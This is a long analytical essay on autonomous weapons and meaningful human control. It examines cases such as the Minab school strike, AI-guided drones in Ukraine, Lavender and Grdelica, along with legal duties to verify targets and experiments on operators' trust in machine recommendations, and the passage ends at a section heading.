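Sometimes the information is years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though other counts differ. The missiles were not autonomous weapons, because people chose the site they flew to. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons because all the human judgement about the target came before launch.

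Much of what is public comes from officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg, and the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted buildings and a football field. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

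Planners reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But commercial images of about that age did show it, so the planners' images may have been older than reported, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. But the age of the information should have been a warning. According to CNN's sources, cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said that commanders did so to save time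 and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If that is right, the flags gave commanders enough reason to have the records checked, even if they didn't know about the school.

The pace of the campaign left little time for checking. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that they prepared target lists with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir that cut hours of work to minutes. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Central Command, which conducted the strike, had earlier cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts.

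Some of the command's staff expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that the software malfunctioned or chose the school itself. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data, but after the strike it added a function that rechecks for intelligence that would disqualify a target. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they suspected human error rather than new technology. Bloomberg's later findings are compatible with that, because relying on software for a check that nobody had set it up to do is a human error.

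Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. As of October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until after the November elections at the earliest, so many details still come from anonymous sources.

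Using an autonomous munition would not have avoided the original mistake, because a crew working from the same database could have drawn the munition's search area around the school, believing it was a military base.

### Wood's case for judging the use, not the weapon

Wood argues that distinction governs what people do with weapons. A commander should therefore ask what an autonomous weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its weaknesses are likely to lead it to attack civilians on the mission at hand, rather than whether the weapon itself "satisfies" distinction. On this view, unpredictability does not make a weapon unlawful in general, but a less predictable weapon suits fewer missions.

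Whether an error rate is acceptable may depend on the mission. Wood accepts that an anti-tank weapon might lawfully operate near construction vehicles if destroying the armour is critical, no available weapon is more discriminating, and the risk to civilians is not excessive. His example of a critical objective is the Rhine bridge at Remagen, which the Allies needed intact in 1945 to advance quickly into Germany. By this reasoning, a commander might accept a military share of 86% to stop a column that is about to overrun a city, but not to destroy a few parked supply trucks.

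In the full version of Wood's "Urban HQ" case, an enemy command centre in a city stands next to an office building with a few dozen workers. Wood assumes that the command centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The guided bomb would kill all five to ten civilians in the command centre and put those next door at small risk. The armed drone would kill three to five of the civilians in the command centre by mistake, because it recognises carried weapons less reliably than combat dress and can take a telephone receiver for a pistol.

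Both weapons stay under the limit of twenty, so proportionality permits either. But Article 57 also requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Wood concludes that the commander must use the drone, except perhaps if a later mission needs it intact.

One could object that the bomb kills a secretary only because she is close to a military objective, while the drone selects her as a target, and that the commander knew before launch that the drone would do this to somebody.

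Wood answers the objection by arguing that the commander directs either weapon at the command centre and that a machine cannot attack anybody. Wood adds that if it were a breach to use a weapon that cannot distinguish well enough, using the bomb would be a worse breach, since it cannot distinguish at all.

Wood is right that it would be perverse to read the rule as forcing the commander to use the weapon that kills more civilians, but his comparison depends on the drone staying inside the command centre. The bomb's effects weaken with distance, whereas the drone's effects end at the walls only if somebody has set a boundary there. Dozens of office workers are next door, many of them holding telephones. The drone mistakes roughly half the civilians in the command centre for soldiers, and with the same error rate in the office it could kill a dozen people or more, which is more than the bomb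 would. Wood does assume a tight geographical limit, and his argument needs it, because without that limit it is hard to say that the commander has directed the drone at the command centre at all.

The example also leaves out a choice that a real commander might have. The drone recognises soldiers' uniforms well, but it kills civilians because it is worse at recognising weapons. A commander who could set it to ignore weapons and attack only people in combat dress would spare most of the cleaners and secretaries and miss few soldiers. If that setting exists, the duty to minimise civilian harm seems to require using it, just as it might require a commander who has only the bomb to wait until the cleaners have gone home. Mistaken targeting therefore matters even if Wood is right about distinction, because a commander who expects it has to look for a way to prevent it.

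The ICRC rejects Wood's starting point. It counts each engagement as a separate attack, so it holds that the user must assess all of the possible strikes when activating the weapon. Wood also notes that some scholars, and by his account the International Criminal Court, would regard even the bomb as a breach of distinction, because the attacker can destroy the command centre only by killing the civilians in it. He replies that this view would reward armies for hiding behind hostages.

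### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In Wood's example, people choose the building and the drone chooses whom to shoot inside it. A Russian attack in 2026 reportedly divided the choice in a similar way. The main account is *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, by the New York Times reporter Kramer. On 6 July a small Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian experts and officers told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that once it was close it chose its exact target without human help. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the drone's developers had trained it to recognise.

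Meduza's *NYT* (2026) presents evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code specifying which kinds of target to attack.

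The code is the most important part of this evidence. A missing antenna proves less, because both sides also use drones that fly to preset coordinates. The Times photographed computers from two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of how that drone worked comes entirely from Ukrainian officials and experts. The account is plausible, but it lacks Russia's side, and nobody outside Ukraine appears to have examined the code.

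The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone could not get round a building near the petrol station and never reached its target. If that account is accurate, the drone failed at navigation. Nobody has reported that its software mistook a person or a house for a propane tank, so the deaths are not evidence of poor discrimination in the usual sense.

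The human choice of target looks worse, because a petrol station is normally a civilian object. It could become a military objective, such as by supplying fuel to army vehicles, but nobody in these reports suggests that this one did. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres, and that the reason for choosing these targets was unclear.

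If the petrol station was civilian, better target recognition would not have made the attack lawful. A drone that worked perfectly would have hit the station's propane tanks, perhaps killing more people than the crash did. On the available evidence, the failure lay mainly with the people who chose the site, and before them with those who trained the software to look for an object that is rarely military.

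### Devitt's advance control directive

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders think through their decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive", which would govern the weapon while it is out of contact. Supervisors may contribute little during the operation, because some autonomous systems act faster than people can follow and others do almost nothing for so long that people stop paying attention.

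The model comes from medicine, where a patient can use an advance care directive to state which treatments doctors may give after the patient can no longer decide. These directives emerged in the 1970s, when people near the end of life wanted to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. Devitt treats them as a legal precedent for holding a person responsible for a decision that others act on later, even if the result is death.

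To prepare a military version, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and operational experts. They would run the weapon through simulated missions, slowing fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow and judge each decision. The directive would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. During the mission, the weapon would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive, act within the authorised limits and keep a record for later review. Devitt argues that any justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

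The medical model also sets a standard for real approval. A directive carries more legal weight if a well-informed patient reached it through sustained conversations with medical experts than after a single talk. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information, chosen to serve someone's agenda, could not be morally responsible for the result. The Minab strike suggests that commanders should also have a duty to ask about gaps in their information. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders were warned that their information was incomplete and approved the targets anyway.

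Devitt acknowledges that medical evidence casts doubt on whether such a directive can cover events that nobody foresaw. Advance care directives have been of some use, for instance to patients with dementia, but a large body of research has not linked them to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover the choice that eventually arises. Devitt replies that, unlike human beings, autonomous systems can be restricted to a few functions that people are able to plan for, and cannot revise or depart from what those people authorised.

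This is a good reply when people can foresee an event but not when it will happen. The crew over the valley could guess that refugees might come and instruct the munition to break off if it counts more than 50 vehicles. If the column has stayed in place, 40 of those 50 will be civilian, and 92% of the vehicles the munition flags will still be military. Counting vehicles is also much easier for software than deciding who is using them.

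The weapon's inability to depart from the directive becomes dangerous when something happens that nobody foresaw. When a patient's directive doesn't fit the case, a relative or another trusted person who knows the patient's values can interpret it, but nobody can do this for a munition without a data link. Suppose that, after launch, the two sides agree by radio on a truce so that the enemy can evacuate the town in its army trucks. The munition will detect a column of army trucks, which is the target the directive describes. A rule to hold fire in unfamiliar conditions would not help, because nothing in the camera's view is unfamiliar.

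Devitt's own military examples support the same conclusion. Devitt cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt concludes that both commanders and their autonomous systems need to be agile. Agility is difficult to achieve in a system whose main safeguard is that it never deviates.

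Calling the commander's approval consent is also a problem, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander accepts risks mainly on behalf of civilians who have not agreed to them. Devitt answers the related objection that commanders are not putting themselves in danger by saying that they face legal responsibility and moral injury, meaning lasting psychological harm from doing or allowing something wrong. These are good reasons for commanders to be careful, but they don't give them the authority to consent for other people.

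A directive is closer to a detailed order that includes its reasons. It can show afterwards whether the commander prepared for foreseeable events. For unforeseeable ones, the commander can approve in advance only the risk of sending a weapon where surprises are likely. A small area and a short time limit reduce that risk, even though nobody can list the surprises.

### Twenty seconds per target

Devitt's procedure takes time that armies at war may not spend on it. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine what six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had told him about Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It marked people as suspected militants, officers then approved them as targets, and aircraft crews dropped the bombs.

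According to the officers, Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong. The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

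If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 whom Lavender had marked wrongly, and one officer could approve the whole list in just over 200 hours. The 20-second check could remove a woman from the list, but it could not detect a man who shared a militant's name or used a phone that a militant had once owned. Spending longer on the same check would not have helped much. An officer making such a brief check is also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it.

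Some of the approvals were out of date within hours. Officers told Abraham that the military sometimes bombed a house because the target had been there earlier in the day, without checking again, and killed his family after he had left.

An officer who received a name from Lavender could at least have looked into that person, but a crew that sends an autonomous munition to attack military vehicles in a valley approves targets it has not identified and may never see. Before launch, the crew can check only the settings, the weapon's known error rates and the age of the last report from the valley.

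## Guidance in flight: confirming, redirecting and aborting a strike

A munition that sends back video lets its crew see what has changed in the valley since the scouts' last report. The operator may see that the column has left, or that a family is climbing into an abandoned army truck. The operator may also notice things the software does not check for, such as a bus pulling up beside a tank. The software could identify the tank correctly, and the strike could still kill everyone on the bus.

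Fresh information helps only if the operator can act on it. The operator needs a working link to the munition, enough time to decide, a picture that shows the relevant details, enough attention to study it and the authority to refuse the strike. Jamming and speed can remove several of these at once.

### Forms of late control

An operator can choose the target from live video, as the pilot of a remotely controlled drone does. The software can instead propose a target and wait for approval, or announce a strike and give the operator a few seconds to veto it. Even during the munition's final approach, the operator may be able to abort the strike or divert the munition to empty ground.

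In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey sorts human control into five levels adapted from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines the target and decides on each attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the software suggests | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
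| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that the software has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto a strike that will otherwise go ahead | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing after activation | Unacceptable |

Sharkey treats aborting as part of level 1 rather than as a separate level. Level 1 includes a rapid means of stopping the attack, because even a well-chosen target can change.

If the munition needs approval to strike, a distracted operator or a broken link prevents the strike, but if the operator has only a veto, distraction lets the strike go ahead. Sharkey objects that a veto therefore undermines the legal presumption of civilian status.

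Sharkey rejects systems that propose a target for a person to approve, because they encourage automation bias. That danger is real, but it does not justify rejecting every such system, because someone with five minutes and a clear picture of one proposed target may think harder than someone with ten seconds to choose from a list of twenty.

The United States draws a different conclusion from the same worry. Its delegation to the United Nations talks argued that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little if any judgement, and that automation can itself be a way of carrying out human judgement (cited in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020). CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) points out that American policy does not require an operator to approve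 or supervise every engagement.

### What an attentive operator adds

The classifier produced on average 9.5 correct flags and 10 false ones over the area with 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles. Suppose an operator checks every flag and rejects 80% of the false ones and 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 0.95 × 9.5 = 9.0 military vehicles and 0.2 × 10 = 2 civilian ones, so the military share rises from 49% to about 82%.

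A hurried operator at the same screen rejects only 20% of the false flags and 1% of the correct ones. That leaves 9.4 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones, so about 54% are military. Both cases would satisfy a rule that required only human approval.

Engineers could get better results without an operator than with a hurried one by raising the threshold from medium to high, which left 8 correct flags and 2 false ones in the earlier table. The attentive operator also leaves 2 civilian vehicles flagged but keeps 9 correct flags, so late guidance is worth having when it works well. A stricter threshold protects civilians better than late guidance that works badly.

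### When the link fails

Radio links are least reliable in the heaviest fighting. In Ukraine, both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots, and many drones have crashed before reaching a target. Both sides have responded with software that finishes the attack. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes how the drone locks on to the image of a target and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. One pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank, 20 kilometres away, without this help.

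The technology spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported about 10,000 Ukrainian drones with an autonomous final approach, and cited an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%. According to Trench Art, small short-range drones were the first to use the technology on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range drones followed in 2026.

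Operators can also lose the picture without any jamming. In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko explains that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. The Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive or sharp turn can break the connection. The operator thus tends to lose contact just when the drone is close enough to give the best view.

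When a person has picked the target and the drone only finishes the approach, the human decision may be a few seconds old at impact. An abort signal cannot save a child who runs into the road in those seconds. But a decision a few seconds old is far better than one based on a scouts' report from six hours earlier, and a drone that holds its course may endanger bystanders less than one that falls at random. Breaking Defense reported that the new drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely controlled ones. That figure does not measure whether the targets were chosen correctly.

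Software that finishes a drone's approach can also end up choosing its target. The pilot who attacked the tank told Pavlov and Hunder that the software had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marks a point from a few kilometres away, it adjusts to the car. With two cars near the mark, the software might determine which one the drone hits. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that the software on long-range drones analyses live video in the last phase to identify military equipment.

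An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a further step, in which the operator guides a drone to an area and the drone searches for a target on its own if contact fails. At that point it becomes an autonomous weapon. The same expert warns that a system error on a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Drones without an antenna, like the Russian ones sent against the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive guidance in flight.

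Armed forces can protect the link from radio jamming by running a fibre-optic cable from the pilot to the drone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that autonomous final guidance may be cheaper, so armies may move away from late human control to save money as well as out of necessity.

The crew has to decide beforehand what the munition will do if the link fails. Suppose the link fails for a random half of the flags in the example.

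| Situation | Military vehicles let through | Civilian vehicles let through | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Hurried operator, link works | 9.4 | 8 | 54% |
| Attentive operator, link works | 9.0 | 2 | 82% |
| Attentive operator, link fails half the time, munition strikes anyway | 9.3 | 6 | 61% |
| Attentive operator, link fails half the time, munition breaks off | 4.5 | 1 | 82% |

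Aborting a strike when the munition loses contact with its operator protects civilians, but it also lets an enemy halve the munition's usefulness with a jammer. Armies therefore have a strong reason to set the munition to strike anyway.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a munition that could search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers. According to CNAS, leaders feared that it would hit the wrong targets, particularly over larger areas or on longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check its targets, but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack. The military tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it, which avoided the choice between adding the link and relying on the munition alone.

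### The train at Grdelica

Even with a working link, the operator may see the danger too late. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia* cites a newspaper report that the aircraft was an F-15E firing an AGM-130. This bomb steers by satellite at first, and a crew member can guide it by video as it nears the target. While the first bomb was in the air, a passenger train from Belgrade moved onto the bridge.

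NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the train appeared on the screen less than a second before impact, too late to steer the bomb away. Critics later showed that NATO had played the cockpit video to journalists at several times its real speed. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, by a committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY), concluded that even by the critics' estimate, the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

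Seven seconds, though it might be enough for someone watching for trains, is very little time for someone concentrating on an aim point to notice movement at the edge of the picture, recognise it as a passenger train, decide to abandon the attack and find somewhere harmless to send the bomb. The movement is also harder to notice because, as the bomb approaches, the camera in its nose shows the aim point in more detail but less of what is around it.

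The crew then attacked the bridge again. According to initial reports in The Independent, the first bomb had brought down cables and stranded the electric train on the bridge, and the second exploded beside the carriages and blew two of them off. Clark said that the crew had aimed at the other end of the bridge, that smoke and cloud covered it, and that the train had slid forward. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* puts the identified dead at 15 and estimates that more than 50 people died.

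Lack of time may explain the first bomb but not the second. When the crew released the second bomb, it knew that a train was there but kept to the plan it had taken off with. Amnesty International argued that the attack should have stopped at that point unless destroying the bridge then was important enough to justify the likely deaths. The tribunal's committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and found that the crew had not aimed at the train. Its members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but they all advised against an investigation.

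### The Patriot shootdowns

Missile defence leaves even less time. The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire by itself while operators supervise. According to CNAS, it has an automatic mode because a large raid would overwhelm the operators, and crews can switch back to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a radar-homing missile and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Sharkey blames the need for operators to veto an attack quickly. That is a general problem, but it explains the Tornado case less well, because the Patriot crew launched the interceptor themselves after the aircraft failed to return an identification signal. They could have held fire, but they believed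 a missile was coming at them, and their screen showed little evidence to the contrary.

Allied aircraft flew thousands of sorties for every missile that Iraq fired, so false flags were likely even at a low error rate, as in the area with 500 civilian vehicles. But the Patriot crews had only seconds to tell the false flags from the real ones. The US Army responded partly by trying to improve the crews' vigilance, an effort led by Hawley (2017), an expert on how people work with machines in air defence.

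Crews can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a correct identification, so a late human decision can add an error as well as remove one. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. CNAS attributes the disaster to commanders overloaded by simultaneous threats.

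### Experiments on trust in the machine

In an early experiment, Cummings tested an interface for supervising and allocating Tactical Tomahawk missiles, which she explains supervisors can redirect in flight. Older Tomahawks could not change course after launch. Sharkey reports that operators who only had to approve or reject the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The task was mainly allocating missiles, so the experiment shows more about how people handle a computer's advice under pressure than about how well they recognise civilians. In a related study, Cummings measured how much instant messages degraded supervisors' performance, a realistic problem for operators who must also talk to their headquarters.

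More recent experiments come closer to the question of whom to attack. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw eight grey images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

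When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3% of cases in an online experiment with 423. After the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests they took the imagined deaths seriously.

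Kahn and colleagues found much less deference. They asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, giving them 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age in nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

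The main comparison by Kahn and colleagues covered the easier trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because the trials include those in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Cadets did so in about 44% of the trials in the main comparison and the public in about 45%.

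Military training may explain some of the gap between cadets and the public, but cadets also differed in other ways, such as scoring 77% in the practice round against the public's 52%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training probably does not explain why Holbrook and colleagues found so much more deference, since the untrained public in the aircraft study also usually kept their own answers.

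The difference may arise because Kahn and colleagues' participants could compare a visible wing with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. Holbrook's participants who gave way to the robot had been less sure of their first answer (about 49% confident) than those who resisted (66%). If this explanation is right, a blurred or distant image makes operators both less accurate and more likely to defer to the software, whose accuracy may suffer from the same blur.

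Neither experiment reproduces a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to military procedures, and the cadets knew that nobody would die. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical decisions in a military setting, no participant who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and many questioned its moral judgement. But people can follow advice without noticing, and they may trust a machine to recognise a truck even if they distrust it about ethics.

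The console's design also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A console that lets operators approve a strike with one press but requires a written reason to refuse one would discourage them from stopping a mistaken strike.

Orders would have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even people without automation bias can make bad decisions. If their account is right, the officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names worked under such pressure. An operator who must answer to a commander for every missed tank, but to nobody for wrongly approving a strike on a tractor, has little authority to refuse a strike even when the system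 provides a button for it.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome shared with a machine. In their model, the operator contributes nothing if the machine's classification of an object is enough on its own to predict whether the strike goes ahead, and decides everything if the classification doesn't help predict it at all.

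The model measures uncertainty by entropy, *H*. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit when the chances are even. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is whether the strike goes ahead, the human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *Y* is known, *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

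In the example, the attentive operator approves about 11 of the 510 vehicles, so *H*(*Z*) is 0.150 bits. The software flags 19.5 vehicles (3.8%), and the operator approves 57% of those. The uncertainty is 0.988 bits for a flagged vehicle and zero for an unflagged one, because the munition ignores it. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.038 × 0.988, or about 0.038 bits, and the human share is 0.038 / 0.150, or about 25%. For the hurried operator, the human share is about 9%.

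Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects and an operator who makes the best possible use of its advice. They rate the weapon and the operator by how well each separates targets from everything else. When the weapon's rating is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20%. When it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. The share is higher when the two weigh mistakes very differently, since an operator who worries more about civilian deaths than the designers did has reason to discount the weapon's advice.

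In the model, requiring approval and allowing a veto can give the same human share, because the same person makes the final decision in both. The model seems to contradict Sharkey, who puts the two on different levels, because it leaves out time. An operator with unlimited time can refuse equally well by withholding approval or by vetoing. With only four seconds, an operator who must act to prevent a strike is in a much worse position than one who can prevent it by withholding approval.

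*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students. The students judged whether rectangles on a screen came from a batch of longer, defective items, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. The task was harder for half of the students, and everyone worked with both a good machine and a poor one.

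| Student's task | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap came from students who could see little but had a good machine. They should have left nearly all of the decision to the machine, but they kept almost half of it for themselves, so they separated good items from bad ones less well than the machine did alone.

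The human share measures how much a person influences the outcome, even when that influence is harmful. If an operator tossed a coin for each flag in the valley, the human share would be about 28%, slightly more than the attentive operator's 25%, but the military share of approved targets would stay at 49%. A high human share therefore does not show that the supervisor protects anyone, though a very low one is good evidence that the supervisor is only nominal, which matters when someone later looks for a person to blame.

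### When operator and software see the same image

The model assumes that the human and the machine draw on uncorrelated information, as when one looks at a camera image while the other analyses radar signals. But the operator of a loitering munition often looks at the same video that the software has just classified.

Suppose that an operator, working alone, would mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, or 25 of the 500 in the area. If the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, the operator will wrongly approve 5% of the ten false flags, or one every two missions on average. But the software flags the civilian vehicles that look most like military ones. If all ten are among the 25 that the operator would mistake for military vehicles, the operator will approve every one of them. A test on all 500 vehicles would give the operator the same score of 95% in both cases.

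Real cases probably fall between these extremes. The distant tractor with the hot engine looks like an armoured carrier to both software and people, for the same reasons. Other objects fool only the software, which may mistake a bus for a tank because the bus is standing on sand. An operator who can see the bus clearly will reject that identification at once. Late guidance is therefore best at removing errors that a person can easily spot, and weakest against those that a person would also make.

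The software's label can make the overlap worse. Sharkey warns that people under pressure quickly build a story around what they expect to see, so they may mistake farm workers loading muckrakes on to a truck for fighters loading rifles. A box on the screen marked "military" creates that expectation. The effect can continue even without the software. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its kind of error after the researchers took it away.

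One remedy is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest pausing for deliberation before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request, though the evidence they cite comes from a task about planning healthy meals. Their own participants answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. A pause also can't help operators identify a target if the image doesn't contain the information they need.

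Different evidence can show an operator that a strike should be called off. A second drone may show a red cross on the side of the truck, and a wider view may show that the man firing a rifle is shooting at a wolf among his goats, as in another of Sharkey's examples. Some of the most useful evidence does not come from images. An operator who has heard about a truce that lets the enemy evacuate the town in army trucks can call off the strike, even though the software has classified the trucks correctly.

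## Can the duty to verify a target be met before launch?

A crew that launches a munition without a data link has to do all its own checking before launch. Lawyers disagree about whether that can satisfy Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Under this provision, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that its targets are lawful. The duty is also part of customary law, so it binds countries that never joined the Protocol, including the United States.

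### The four parts of verification

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. Attackers must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable that information is, and classify the target under the law. They must also confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they classified, which Sari calls individuation.

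In a planned NATO air strike, analysts find a possible target and collect intelligence about it in a folder. Other staff then test the intelligence, a review with legal advice determines whether the target is a military objective, and a commander approves the strike. All of them work from a description, sometimes weeks before the attack. Only the people who carry out the strike, who must first positively identify the target, connect the description to a real object. At Minab, the missiles hit the site that planners had chosen, but verification had failed much earlier, when nobody established that the information about the site was still reliable.

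The difficulty with autonomous weapons is verifying each particular target. In Sari's example, a crew may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular shape, because the Protocol refers to "the objectives to be attacked". The paper also cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. In that case, judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal refused to assess attacks by the character of the zone in which they took place, and held that attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets case by case. The judgment did not concern autonomous weapons, but it suggests that a crew cannot meet the duty by verifying a whole valley at once.

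Attackers must also keep verifying the target until they attack. The British military manual tells commanders to review target lists constantly as circumstances change, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals make clear that a target's place on an approved list is not enough.

### How much effort and how much certainty

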